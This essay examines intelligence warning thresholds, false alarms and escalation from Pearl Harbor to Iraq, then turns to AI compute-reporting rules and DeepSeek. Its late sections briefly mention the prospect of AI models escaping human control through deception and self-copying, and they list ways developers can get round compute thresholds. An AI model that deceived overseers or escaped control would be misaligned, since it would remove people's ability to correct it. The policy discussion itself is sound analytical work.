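For an office that must work with the skill it has, the choice depends on what each mistake costs. Let C_F be the cost of a needless alert and C_M the cost of a miss. If a finding has probability p of being significant, filing it away costs p × C_M on average, and sending it up costs (1 − p) × C_F. Sending is cheaper when

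p > C_F / (C_F + C_M).

The low threshold produces one fewer miss than the high threshold and about 40 more false alarms, so it is better if a miss is more than about 40 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is exactly 40 times as bad, the rule is to escalate anything with more than a 2.4 per cent chance of being significant. Most officials would probably find that figure uncomfortably low, but few would hesitate to accept 40 wasted phone calls to learn of a serious cyber weapon in time.

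The rule's 2.4 per cent applies to the weakest finding the office still sends up, and the average alert is much stronger than that. So the fact that 7 per cent of low-threshold alerts turn out to be real does not mean the office should send up more. Under the bell-curve assumptions, the weakest finding that clears the low threshold has only about a 1.4 per cent chance of being significant, and the weakest that clears the high one has about a 7 per cent chance. When a miss is as bad as 40 false alarms, the ideal threshold therefore lies between the two, at a false-alarm rate of roughly 3 per cent.

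The base rate matters as much as the harm each kind of error does. If 50 of the 1,000 developments were significant instead of five, the low threshold would prevent ten more misses than the high one, with about 38 extra false alarms. It would be worth adopting if a miss were at least about four times as bad as a false alarm. An office that set its threshold when important developments were rare should lower it when they become common, even if its skill and the harm from each kind of error have not changed.

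In practice, C_M is the hardest number to estimate. It includes only the harm leaders could have prevented by knowing in time. If they could have done nothing before morning, the delay does very little harm, and the rule supports the White House Situation Room's decision to let the president sleep.

### Alert now or wait

The rule treats escalation as a one-time choice. In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, Blum and Paté-Cornell return to Pearl Harbor with a model that adds the option of waiting for more information. Their analyst sees some signals of an attack while the situation is changing fast. Whether she alerts the decision maker at once or waits depends on how she updates the odds, how quickly the crisis is moving and what she believes the decision maker wants.

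In a simplified version, the analyst will know for certain within a week whether the finding is significant, but waiting wastes a fraction w of what a timely warning would have saved. She should alert now only if p exceeds C_F / (C_F + w × C_M). If a miss is 40 times as bad as a false alarm and the delay wastes a tenth of the benefit, she should wait unless the chance is above 20 per cent. If the delay wastes half, the threshold falls to about 5 per cent. Hillenkoetter's memo to Truman on 9 September 1949 came 12 days before confirmation of the Soviet test. It was justified only if those days were worth something to the president or if a false alarm to him would have done little harm.

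Waiting often provides less certainty than this. In the last few days before the attack on Pearl Harbor, new evidence did not settle the question, partly because land stations in Japan were sending false radio traffic to hide the carriers' absence.

### Does crying wolf wear out the listener?

A false alarm does more harm than the theory has so far allowed if it makes leaders more likely to ignore a later, real warning. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz tested this possibility in experiments collected in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He threatened volunteers with a painful electric shock, cancelled the threat, and then announced a second, similar one, which frightened them less. He called this loss of fear the false alarm effect, and found it fairly strong and reliable when he varied how probable the threat was and whether he cancelled it early or late. Fear of a shock in a laboratory is very different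 from a president's attention, though, and an official can take a warning seriously without being frightened.

Bliss and colleagues (1995) tested conditions closer to those of a working office in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*. They gave 138 undergraduates a demanding hand-and-eye task and interrupted it with cockpit-style alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 per cent were genuine. Most students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, answering roughly a quarter when a quarter were genuine. This is a poor strategy, because someone who cannot tell the alarms apart should answer all of them if missing an emergency would do enough harm, and none otherwise.

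Leaders who behaved like these students would reverse the result of the worked example. With the low threshold, they would respond to 7 per cent of alerts, which is on average 0.3 of the year's four hits. With the high threshold, they would respond to 23 per cent, or 0.7 of the three hits. The high threshold would therefore be better however harmful a miss was. Real leaders use more judgement in choosing which alerts to take seriously, but the low threshold, with four hits to the high threshold's three, still keeps its advantage only if leaders respond to its alerts more than three-quarters as often.

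Governments face few wars and keep their alerts secret, so it is hard to learn from them whether responses fall that far. The figures here again come from tornadoes. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) used a statistical model of tornado deaths and injuries from 1986 to 2004 to compare areas of the United States with higher and lower false-alarm ratios. Other things being equal, an increase of one standard deviation in the local ratio raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent and expected injuries by 14 to 32 per cent. They also estimated that the national fall in false alarms over the period had reduced deaths by 4 to 11 per cent.

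The harm from extra false alarms was about as large as the benefit from longer notice. Simmons and Sutter therefore concluded that the weather service could not save lives by raising or lowering its threshold for warnings. On these figures, Betts was right about the threshold, and forecasters had already set it about as well as they could.

The 2011 tornado season seemed to confirm the effect. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* (2017), almost 80 per cent of warnings in Birmingham, Alabama, were false that year, and the forecaster James Spann had "no doubt" that false alarms killed people. The National Weather Service found that frequent sirens in Joplin, Missouri, had made many residents desensitised or complacent. But both judgements came after a disaster, when people were trying to explain why victims had not taken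 shelter.

*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) examines what people did when they heard a warning, which casualty figures can't show. Between 2008 and 2010 the team telephoned 804 people within weeks of 17 severe weather events or warnings in their counties. About 65 per cent rated the frequency of false alarms at one or two on a scale of one to ten, although in most of the areas more than half of warnings had been false. Yet people in counties where a larger share of warnings had actually been false were less likely to take any protective action, and less likely to shelter in particular. How common they believed false alarms to be made no difference to what they did.

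In that survey, each additional percentage point of false alarms was associated with about 2 per cent lower odds of taking any protective action, and about 5 per cent lower odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing. Moving from the high to the low threshold in the worked example raises the false-alarm ratio by about 16 points. If leaders reacted as households did, the low threshold would normally still come out ahead if the odds fell by 2 per cent per point, but could fall behind if they fell by 5 per cent. Trainor and colleagues urge caution about these results. Only 11 per cent of the households they tried to reach took part, and women, white people and the over-65s were overrepresented.

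A larger study found no such effect. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, ran four online surveys with 4,162 adults in the south-eastern states in the summer of 2016 and matched the answers to five years of warnings in each county. The local false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people had acted on a warning. People who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to act, perhaps because those who follow the weather closely notice more warnings and more false alarms. Earlier research on hurricanes and floods had mostly found no cry-wolf effect either.

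The studies may disagree because false alarms were so common in the south-eastern counties. On average, 87 or 88 per cent of warnings there had been false, and about 30 per cent of respondents lived in counties where every warning had been. If people had already discounted warnings as much as they were going to, a few more false ones would change little. Simmons and Sutter's result is also harder to dismiss because they counted deaths and injuries, while the two surveys relied on people's accounts of their own behaviour. However, places with many false alarms may differ from others in ways that Simmons and Sutter's model did not capture.

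Wartime Ukraine is a closer match to national security. The University of Michigan's *Researchers find lifesaving impact of early warning systems in Ukraine* (2023) describes a study by researchers at Michigan, the University of Chicago and the polling firm Ipsos. The study found that public responses to government alerts prevented as many as 45 per cent of casualties in the first few months of the war, but that the alerts also became less effective over time. Exhaustion could explain the decline as well as false alarms could.

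Overall, the evidence supports a moderate cry-wolf effect that varies a good deal with circumstances. It gives little support to the idea that a handful of needless alerts would ruin an office's credibility. The harm per false alarm probably rises with their number, so an office choosing between 10 and 50 a year should not assume that each of the extra 40 would do the same harm. Nobody has published a comparable measurement for presidents or prime ministers.

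### False alarms made on purpose

An enemy can also create false alarms. Copple recounts that from the late 1960s, Egypt held yearly exercises near the Suez Canal that simulated an invasion of Israeli-held territory. Israeli analysts grew used to seeing troops gather each year and go home. About a week before the attack of October 1973, Egypt announced that it was calling up reservists for the exercise, and then publicly released 20,000 of them. Israel had counted on at least two days' notice to call up its own reserves, but it began a partial call-up only on the morning of 6 October, the day the war started.

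Fatigue was only part of the analysts' mistake. They also believed that Egypt would not go to war without long-range bombers and enough Scud missiles to deter an Israeli counterattack, so they watched its airfields. Egypt's plan did not need the bombers. In signal detection terms, the deception and the wrong theory had lowered Israel's sensitivity, so its analysts learned less from the same troop movements than they should have. With a lower threshold, Israel would have had to call up reserves for every exercise for several years, at great expense.

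Officials can become less responsive to warnings even when no enemy is trying to deceive them, as is the case with most technical developments. If a company advertises every product as a breakthrough, officials learn to discount the word, even when it is accurate.

### Saying how likely it is

Part of the damage from a false alarm may come from the wording of the warning. Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, tested this with 240 students at two American universities. In each of 100 rounds, a player either paid a fixed cost (25 tokens for half the players, 75 for the rest) or risked losing 100 tokens. All of them knew that losses would occur in about half of the rounds overall. Some received no other information, while others received the exact probability of a loss in each round, a recommendation to take the risk or pay the cost, or both.

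Paying avoids the loss completely, so the best policy is to pay whenever the probability of the loss exceeds the cost of paying divided by the loss. This is the escalation rule in another form. C_F is the cost of paying needlessly, and C_M is the extra cost of not paying when the loss occurs, which equals the loss minus the cost of paying.

Since the recommendations followed the best policy exactly, they should have worked as well as the probabilities. They worked better when they matched what players would have done anyway, but the probabilities worked better when the advice was to depart from players' usual choice, as it is with any alert. A player who obeys a firm instruction and then sees that the danger did not appear feels misled, whereas one who read "80 per cent" had reason to expect that one time in five. Bolton and Katok found a stronger cry-wolf effect with recommendations, and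 found that giving both kinds of advice captured most of the benefits of each. In a follow-up, explaining how the recommendations were worked out was a poor substitute for giving players the probabilities.

This favours escalation messages that give the odds and then the actions a leader might take. Conditions in the experiment differed from those in a watch centre, since the stakes were a few dollars and the danger materialised half the time. When only one alert in ten is real, honest odds will prepare leaders for false alarms but may also give them a reason to stop reading.

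### The incentives of the person who warns

The cost rule is based on costs to the country, but the official who applies it also has a career to consider. Grabo's *Warning Intelligence* points out that failures such as Pearl Harbor are famous, while successes often go unnoticed even inside the government because people can rarely prove that a warning averted a disaster. An analyst whose alert leads to a successful precaution may get no credit, and the alert may even be recorded as a false alarm because nothing happened.

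The former intelligence officer in The Cipher Brief describes a similar imbalance among the policymakers who receive warnings. Policymakers who act on a warning that proves wrong visibly lose political capital, damage relationships and gain a reputation for crying wolf. If they ignore a warning that proves right, they also suffer, but share the blame with predecessors, colleagues and the institution. An analyst deciding whether to wake her superiors is in much the same position. Suppose a miss harms the country 40 times as much as a false alarm, but harms her only five times as much. The country needs her to escalate once the chance of a real threat reaches 2.4 per cent, but even if she is honest and has good judgement, her own interest is to wait until it passes 17 per cent.

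After a public disaster, the incentive can reverse. Investigators look for people who knew and kept quiet, and they have little reason to count the needless alerts of earlier years. An analyst who fears such an inquiry above all else will report everything, and leaders will get the many false alarms that Betts expected. An agency may therefore alternate between reporting too little and reporting too much without anyone having decided on either.

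Written rules can correct some of this. The American directive on CRITIC messages tells officials to send when in doubt, so an officer can cite it when an alert proves mistaken. The Cipher Brief's contributor wants senior leaders to defend subordinates who acted prudently on sound intelligence, even when the worst case does not occur. He calls this the hardest of his proposed reforms because it means changing a culture. The tornado interviews suggest that many people would accept such a defence. Asked what a false alarm was, 41 per cent described a reasonable warning of something that then failed to happen, and 35 per cent described a warning issued without good cause. The distinction did not predict who took shelter, but a fair superior would draw it. Hillenkoetter's memo of September 1949 listed a volcano among the possible causes of the radioactivity, and he could have defended the memo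 easily if a volcano had been responsible.

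## Warning offices and indicator lists, 1973 to 2011

The Arab-Israeli war of October 1973 surprised both Israel and Washington. An official post-mortem called the American analysis "quite simply, obviously, and starkly—wrong", which Batchelder, in *Combating Surprise*, quotes as the verdict every analyst dreads. *National Intelligence Warning*, an article written around 1980 for an internal NSA journal, gives the agencies' own diagnosis, which was that they had seen the signs of war and reported them properly, but nobody had turned them into a clear warning to national decision makers.

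The CRITIC network could not have fixed this, because it delivered individual facts quickly and the facts were already arriving. Leaders lacked a joint judgement about what the facts meant. The interagency Watch Committee had met weekly since 1950 to provide one, but it too had failed to give a clear warning.

### The Alert Memorandum

Henry Kissinger, the National Security Adviser, complained some months after the war that the agencies were not warning him adequately of coming crises. On 28 August 1974 William Colby, the director of central intelligence, proposed a new kind of document, soon called the Alert Memorandum. He stressed that it would need no new machinery, staff or money. The agency heads endorsed the proposal two weeks later, and Colby sent out three memoranda before they approved formal procedures in January 1975.

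Any agency could propose a memorandum, but in practice the director always did, through a national intelligence officer. This senior official covered one region or subject on behalf of all the agencies. He wrote the draft and cleared it with his counterparts at the other agencies. If time was short, the director could let him skip some or all of this consultation, but the text had to state how much had taken place. Agencies could add dissents but rarely did. They may have agreed, or officers may have softened each draft until nobody objected.

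The drafter had to cover the specific evidence from all sources, its possible consequences for the United States, how well the agencies were watching the situation, and anything more they should do. He was supposed to write as early as possible and to warn of what might happen without trying to predict it.

Warning systems may have been most useful for prompting closer watching. According to *A Handbook of Warning Intelligence*, a classified textbook from 1972, the earliest warning is usually a sense of unease rather than a firm assessment, and sometimes the most a warning system can do is get more intelligence collection started. A leader who would not move troops on weak evidence may still agree to send a reconnaissance flight, so the threshold for escalating that kind of request can be much lower.

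The agencies issued about 24 memoranda in the first two years, with none in eight of those months. Then they stopped for more than two years. *National Intelligence Warning* links the gap to the change of administration after the 1976 election, but the last memorandum before the gap went out in early August 1976, three months before the vote. In August 1978, a House committee's staff urged the director to put one person in charge of warning. The memoranda resumed that November, at about one a month.

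At that rate leaders had little reason to ignore the memoranda. The NSA article calls many of them "remarkably accurate", but its author ran the office that managed the NSA's watch centre and had a stake in the system. Censors have also removed the article's examples. A fair assessment would need a count of the crises for which nobody wrote a memorandum, which the article does not give.

### One officer for warning

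The new post was the National Intelligence Officer for Warning. Colby's drafting group had discussed the idea at its first meeting in September 1974, four years before the director acted on it. Richard Lehman, a senior CIA official, was the first to hold the job. He chaired an interagency working group that rewrote the outdated procedures, and he could propose Alert Memoranda on any region. He also took over coordinating national warning, which had had no permanent office since the agencies abolished the Watch Committee in 1975.

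The case for such a specialist is that warning analysts find threatening developments because they look for them, which other analysts mostly don't. A task force set up by Robert Gates, then director of central intelligence, reported this in 1992, and Proctor lists it among the differences between warning and ordinary analysis.

Gates's memorandum also defined the subject of warning as events that could draw in American forces or do sudden harm to foreign policy and security, such as coups, wars between other countries and surges of refugees (quoted in Weinbaum, Parachini and colleagues, *Perspectives and Opportunities in Intelligence for U.S. Leaders*, RAND, 2018). A technology that improves a little each month does not easily fit a definition based on events and sudden harm.

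Critics of the post objected that a central office depends on the personality of whoever runs it, and that other analysts may come to think of warning as somebody else's work. The CIA's analysts had long held a rival doctrine, that "every analyst is a warning analyst", according to an introduction to an essay by Davis, a CIA veteran. In 2011 the government adopted that doctrine, abolishing the post and making warning everybody's responsibility. The wish to save money may have contributed. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, was shrinking his office at about that time, and FAS's *Office of Director of National Intelligence to be Downsized* quotes his decision to cut functions that neither law nor executive order required and that he did not consider core missions.

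Critics replied that making everyone responsible for warning leaves nobody accountable for a failure to warn. According to Proctor, this is the central argument of John Gentry and Joseph Gordon's history of warning. Weinbaum and colleagues think the structure matters less than either side supposes, because the analysis is difficult under any arrangement. They are probably right about analysis, but escalation also requires someone to take an odd finding to other agencies. After 2011, analysts outside the Pentagon's own warning network had no warning specialist to bring such a finding to. By 2018 the National Intelligence Council was trying out special warning advisers for some of its officers, which the RAND team saw as a partial return to the old system.

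### How analysts build and weigh an indicator list

Grabo, a warning analyst for the Defense Department for 30 years, wrote the 1972 handbook and taught a generation of analysts how to use indicators. The agencies had begun listing indicators in about 1948, as Soviet pressure on Berlin grew. Analysts use "indication" to mean evidence that an enemy is taking one of the listed steps.

Analysts draw up an indicator list from three kinds of knowledge. Logic and long precedent show what any attacker must do, such as supply his forces and order them to move. The enemy's military doctrine shows how he would carry out an attack. His behaviour in a recent crisis shows what he does in practice, and the best evidence comes from a crisis that ended in war, because then nobody doubts that the preparations were genuine. A good list replaces a broad entry such as "mobilisation" with a dozen or more separate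 steps that a collector could observe.

By the early 1960s the Watch Committee's research staff had a list of 123 items for the Soviet bloc. Ramsey and Boerner's *A Study in Indications Methodology* prints a sample of them, including the movement of long-range bombers to forward bases, cancelled leave and the recall of Soviet scientists from visits abroad.

Grabo expected modest results from such lists. Even a major crisis produces only a fraction of the listed items, and collectors will see only some of those. Early lists sorted items by how long before an attack they should appear, but analysts stopped doing this after it misled them. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had been waiting at the border since May. Grabo thought the people who wrote a list often gained the most from it, because they had to work out in detail how a country goes to war.

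She was equally wary of simply counting how many indicators on a list had been ticked. Political signs cannot be counted like tanks, and a government can fake them more easily, but analysts can tell what the tanks are for only from the political context. Her rule of thumb was that a sudden build-up far beyond what defence requires makes an attack probable.

Ramsey and Boerner tried to put numbers on such judgements. They took seven explanations for Soviet behaviour, from a premeditated surprise attack to a diplomatic crisis with no military intent, and 28 indicators from the list. Five experienced judges scored every indicator against every explanation, from +2 (strong support) to −2 (strong evidence against). They agreed closely on many indicators and hardly at all on others. When the judges explained their scores, it emerged that some of the disputes were about what "limited war" and the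 other labels meant, so the experimenters had to redefine the explanations in much more detail.

The second stage used eight indicators and compared the average scores. Limited war and guerrilla war had almost the same profile, while the three routes to general war each looked distinct. An indicator therefore helps an analyst choose between explanations only if its score differs between them, so one that scores +2 for both is no help, however striking it is.

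In probability theory, the scores can be treated as changes in the odds of an attack. Suppose each point triples the odds, so a +2 multiplies them by nine, and the odds start at 1 to 999. Three independent +2 indications raise them to 729 to 999, a probability of 42 per cent. But if all three come from one cause, they should count only once, and the probability stays below 1 per cent. In 1973 Egypt's yearly exercise explained both the troop movements and the call-up of reservists, so the long list of signs was much weaker evidence of an attack than it seemed.

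### Why the lists suit tanks better than technologies

Weinbaum and colleagues point out that analysts can write indicators only for an outcome they have already imagined, and usually base them on precedent. The method works well for a tank division, which needs fuel, ammunition and transport, belongs to an army with a published doctrine, and may have invaded somewhere before. A new technology has no doctrine, and its developers need not take any particular step before it becomes dangerous.

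The CIA's *Anticipating Strategic-Level Surprise* (2013), a training aid for analysts, makes a related distinction after a review of more than two dozen surprises. It separates sudden hostile acts, such as Pearl Harbor, from the abrupt collapse of a system, such as a government or an economy, and from "tectonic" changes that build up over years or decades. The last group includes industrial and technological revolutions. In most such cases, people already know what is driving the change but fail to grasp its scale until one event makes it obvious, as in the CIA's example of the atomic bomb.

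Indicator lists work badly for tectonic change. Most items would be ticked early and stay ticked, and none would mark the day the change began to need a president's attention. The CIA advises analysts facing such change to bring in experts from many fields, identify the technologies that matter most and think through their effects elsewhere. That helps analysts imagine more outcomes, but it doesn't tell them when to alert the president.

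Indicator lists work better for a state's weapons programme, which has physical steps. To test a nuclear device underground, a country has to dig a shaft, lower the device, lay cables and seal the hole. American analysts knew India would have to take these steps, but they still failed to predict its 1998 tests.

### India in 1998

In late 1995 American satellites photographed preparations at Pokhran, India's desert test site. The American ambassador confronted Indian officials with the evidence, and India held off testing. But Indian engineers also learned from the evidence what the satellites could see. In 1998 they did much of the work at night and put their equipment back in place by morning. An agency that acts openly on an indicator may not be able to rely on it again.

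India tested three nuclear devices on 11 May 1998 and two more on 13 May. The US government learned of the first tests from India's announcement. This was a miss on any definition, since even a few days' warning would have given President Clinton a chance to press India again.

George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, asked David Jeremiah, a retired admiral, to review what had gone wrong. Jeremiah found shortages, including too few human sources and too few people to examine satellite pictures. The Bharatiya Janata Party had taken office in March after promising in its election platform to make India a nuclear power. Jeremiah's main finding was that American intelligence and policy officials had assumed the party would drop this awkward promise once in government, as they expected a Western party to do. They therefore gave little weight to the platform, the most public indicator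 of all. Jeremiah recommended that the agencies bring in outside experts and have someone argue the contrary case, especially after a major change such as a new government.

His advice was to question reassuring assumptions, so it tended to make analysts quicker to raise an alarm. The attacks of September 2001 had a much stronger effect in the same direction.

### Iraq in 2002

The agencies had already been embarrassed over Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991, when inspectors discovered that its nuclear programme had been much further advanced than American analysts had believed.

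In October 2002, after a few weeks' work at the Senate's request, US intelligence agencies produced a joint estimate of Iraq's weapons. They judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme, though the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear part. After the invasion of 2003, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. The content of the estimate was a false alarm, but it did not bring a new subject to leaders' attention, because they were already preoccupied with Iraq.

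The presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported in March 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraqi weapons. It made several findings:

- Analysts began from the belief that Saddam Hussein had kept his weapons, and they treated missing evidence as a sign of concealment. The missile-gap estimators had reasoned in much the same way.
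- The claims about biological weapons depended heavily on one Iraqi informant, code-named Curveball, who had made up his account.
- Most agencies took a purchase of aluminium tubes as evidence of a nuclear programme. Specialists at the Energy Department thought the tubes better suited to ordinary rockets, and they were right.
- The agencies did not make clear how much of the estimate was assumption.
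- Alarming headlines in the president's daily brief, repeated over time, gave an impression of many sources where there were very few.

The commission found no case in which political pressure had made analysts change a judgement, though it acknowledged that the climate did not encourage doubt. Critics have objected that pressure can work without anyone giving an order. Even so, the commission's evidence on the tubes and on Curveball shows serious errors of analysis that can be explained without political pressure.

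This time the remedies made alarms harder to raise. The commission wanted analysts to test rival explanations with structured techniques, but Weinbaum and colleagues note that analysts often skip these because they take time. Britain's parallel inquiry, under Lord Butler, found that readers thought "likely" and "probable" meant different things, while report drafters swapped them for style. American estimates began to state levels of confidence much more carefully.

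American agencies showed the new caution over Syria in 2007. They had high confidence that a building in the desert was a nuclear reactor, but low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme, because they had not found the other facilities such a programme would need. President Bush cited the second judgement when he declined an Israeli request to bomb the site, and Israel destroyed it that September. The analysts had described their evidence accurately. Whether they should have sounded more alarmed depends on how much weight a reactor with no plausible civilian use deserved.

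The inquiries into India and Iraq had opposite effects but found much the same fault. In both cases, analysts had let an assumption decide in advance how much the evidence counted. On India they gave almost no weight to a campaign promise, and on Iraq they took an empty warehouse as proof of deceit. Raising or lowering the threshold will not improve the judgment of analysts who hold the wrong assumption.

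### Did leaders ignore clear warnings?

All of these reforms were based on the assumption that the agencies were at fault, which Douglas Borer, Stephen Twining and Randy Burkett dispute. According to Copple's summary, they argue that the agencies gave unambiguous warning of the Korean War, the Tet Offensive of 1968 in Vietnam and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, but that presidents and defence chiefs largely failed to recognise it because they were pursuing other policies, some of which the warnings contradicted. If they are right, a better rule for escalation would have changed little in those cases.

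Korea involved two surprises, and the thesis fits one better than the other. Before the North Korean invasion of June 1950, the agencies had made no special effort to watch the North. The 1972 handbook quotes a report that the American military attaché in Seoul wrote the day before the attack. He described considerable movement north of the border, said its significance could not be judged, and suggested it might be preparation for manoeuvres. The report was ambiguous, and it reached Washington hours after the invasion started.

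The Chinese intervention that autumn is a much better case. China told India's ambassador in early October that it would fight if American forces crossed into North Korea. American troops were in contact with Chinese units by the end of the month. In mid-November a joint intelligence committee judged large-scale intervention likely, but nobody had ordered General MacArthur to stop his advance when the major Chinese offensive began on 26 November.

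But the analysts had made his job harder by underestimating Chinese numbers, perhaps by half, and by spending much of the summer on fabricated reports about Chinese plans. The Korea Society (2021) describes research by its policy director, Jonathan Corrado, which found that contradictory analysis undercut the warnings about Korea, and that bias and politicisation made each other worse. On this evidence, leaders and analysts share the blame.

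In January 1968, before the Tet offensive, General Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, acted on some of the warning signs. He let a subordinate bring combat battalions back towards Saigon, which probably helped to save the city. But he and the analysts mostly missed the scale of the offensive, which struck towns across the country at nearly the same time. The Johnson administration had spent the previous autumn telling the public that the war was going well, which would have made a forecast of such an attack unwelcome.

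The thesis looks stronger in hindsight, because after any surprise an agency can search months of its own reports for ominous sentences. Grabo, who knew the practice well, counted such sentences as warning only if somebody had singled them out and repeated them at the time. She also thought that most historians of intelligence blamed failures on faulty analysis. By contrast, Gomez (2025), in *What We Mean When We Call Something an Intelligence Failure*, asks whether the term has come to cover problems that were never the agencies' responsibility. Weinbaum and colleagues add a third possibility. In more recent crises, some policymakers said they had been warned but had no workable response.

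In September 1979 the director of central intelligence sent an Alert Memorandum warning that Soviet leaders might be close to committing their own forces to save the Afghan government. The process had worked as intended, and the warning came three months before the invasion. But most analysts still believed that Moscow would add troops gradually and avoid a full-scale intervention, and their later reports to leaders reflected that belief.

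## The first thresholds for AI and the DeepSeek surprise, 2023 to 2025

An Alert Memorandum depended on a senior officer's judgment that something looked wrong, but the first rules for telling a government about an AI model relied on a number. The United States and the European Union each required a company to report a model once its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations computers perform to train it, passed a set limit. In January 2025 a Chinese model, DeepSeek R1, alarmed officials in Washington and investors even though it was well under both limits.

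### The American reporting duty

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (Executive Office of the President, 2023), on 30 October 2023. It targeted general-purpose models that could perform dangerous tasks well, such as helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and escaping human control through deception. Nobody can test for those abilities before a model exists, so until the Commerce Department worked out better criteria, the order's reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences.

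Companies had to tell the department about three things:

- training under way or planned, and how they protected it from attack
- who held the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and how they guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm, including tests on biological weapons, software flaws and the model's ability to copy itself

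Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report it. Such a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days at full speed.

The legal basis was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets a president demand information from industry. The order gave the department 90 days, and its Bureau of Industry and Security sent companies a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline. That September, the bureau proposed permanent reporting rules in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), published in the Federal Register. Each quarter, companies would email the bureau about large training runs under way or planned for the next six months. The bureau would send back questions, and the companies would have 30 days to answer.

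This schedule could delay news of a dangerous test result by months. If a company discovered on 16 April that its model could break into corporate networks, its next notice would be due on 15 July and its answers in mid-August at the earliest. The CRITIC system, by contrast, aimed to deliver its messages within ten minutes. But the bureau was running an industrial survey, and one of its main concerns was whether defence contractors could rely on these models. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds for models or clusters, and that the threshold for models exceeded "all or virtually all models in use".

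The section of the order that created the reporting duty also didn't say what the Commerce Department should do with an alarming report, or which reports should go on to the White House. The closest the order came was a separate instruction to the Department of Homeland Security to send the president a single report on AI and weapons of mass destruction within 180 days. The 10²⁶ limit determined what the government would collect, but officials still had to decide for themselves what to escalate.

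The bureau had not yet finalized its quarterly rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). DeepSeek released R1 the same day.

### The European duty

The EU's AI Act sets a limit ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations. The law presumes that a general-purpose model above it has "high impact capabilities" and so poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the limit or learning that its model will cross it. Because companies plan their computing budgets in advance, the two weeks may start before training does. The company may argue in its notice that the model does not pose this risk. The Commission can also designate a model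 below the limit as a systemic risk, using criteria that include its size and number of users. After six months, the company can ask for a reassessment if it has new evidence.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | 10²⁶ operations; 10²³ for mainly biological data | 10²⁵ operations |
| Who receives the report | Commerce Department | European Commission |
| How fast | One survey in January 2024; quarterly notices proposed | Within two weeks |
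| Effect of crossing | Reporting only | Reporting, testing, reducing risks, securing the model |
| In force | Until 20 January 2025 | From 2 August 2025 |

The EU phased in its notification duty slowly. According to EUbusiness, the Commission could not enforce the rules until 2 August 2026, and models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Like the American reports, the notices go to a regulator, and nothing in the notification procedure requires the Commission to alert a national leader.

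### Why both governments counted operations

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the fullest defence of these limits. Researchers had found that a model's errors fall predictably as its training compute rises, a pattern called a scaling law, and fewer errors usually mean more abilities, including dangerous ones. Compute is also easy to calculate. A company can estimate it before training begins, and the firm that rents out the computers can check the figure without seeing the model. The limits don't affect small companies, because only rich ones can afford such training. A company that uses less compute to avoid the limit normally ends up with a weaker, less worrying model.

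Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. They propose using it only as a first filter, with models above the threshold undergoing capability evaluations that determine what the company has to do. American regulators treat pollution similarly, studying a site closely only if a contaminant exceeds a certain concentration. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) also gives convenience as the main reason laws use compute, since it identifies models of concern in advance, if imperfectly.

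The two limits reflect different attitudes to misses and false alarms. In mid-2024 no company had reported a general-purpose model above 10²⁶, so the American limit would apply only to future models, and officials would have few reports to read. The European limit, by outside estimates, already covered models such as GPT-4. Heim and Koessler treat both as reasonable, but note that a low limit also burdens companies whose models turn out to be harmless.

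Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, objected in 2024 that the relationship between compute and risk was changing too quickly for a fixed compute limit to work. In a paper quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), she called such limits "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Heim and Koessler replied that better algorithms would weaken the link only gradually, and that regulators could move the limit. They also doubted that improvements made after the main training run would let a model skip several generations.

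Pistillo and Villalobos identified four ways to get round a training-compute threshold, which *Beyond Training* (2026) summarises. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, enlarge a model it already has, or have the finished model use far more compute for each answer. The last technique is the basis of reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1, which work through a problem at length before answering. *Beyond Training* surveyed the existing rules and found none that imposes a duty based on compute used after training.

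### What DeepSeek had already published

A hedge fund owner founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou, China, in 2023. The company published its methods in detail and let anyone download its models. By mid-2024 its papers had described a way to cut the memory a model needs to handle long texts, and the training method that would later produce R1. In November 2024 it released a preview of R1 and reported mathematics scores close to those of o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

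The strongest clue came on 26 December 2024, when DeepSeek released V3, the model on which it built R1. In *DeepSeek v3*, a post on his programming blog, Willison thought the training cost was by far the most interesting detail. DeepSeek had used 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a chip slowed down to comply with American export limits, at an estimated cost of $5.6 million. Meta had used about 11 times as many hours to train its largest Llama 3.1 model. Yet V3's test scores were comparable to those of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best models on the market.

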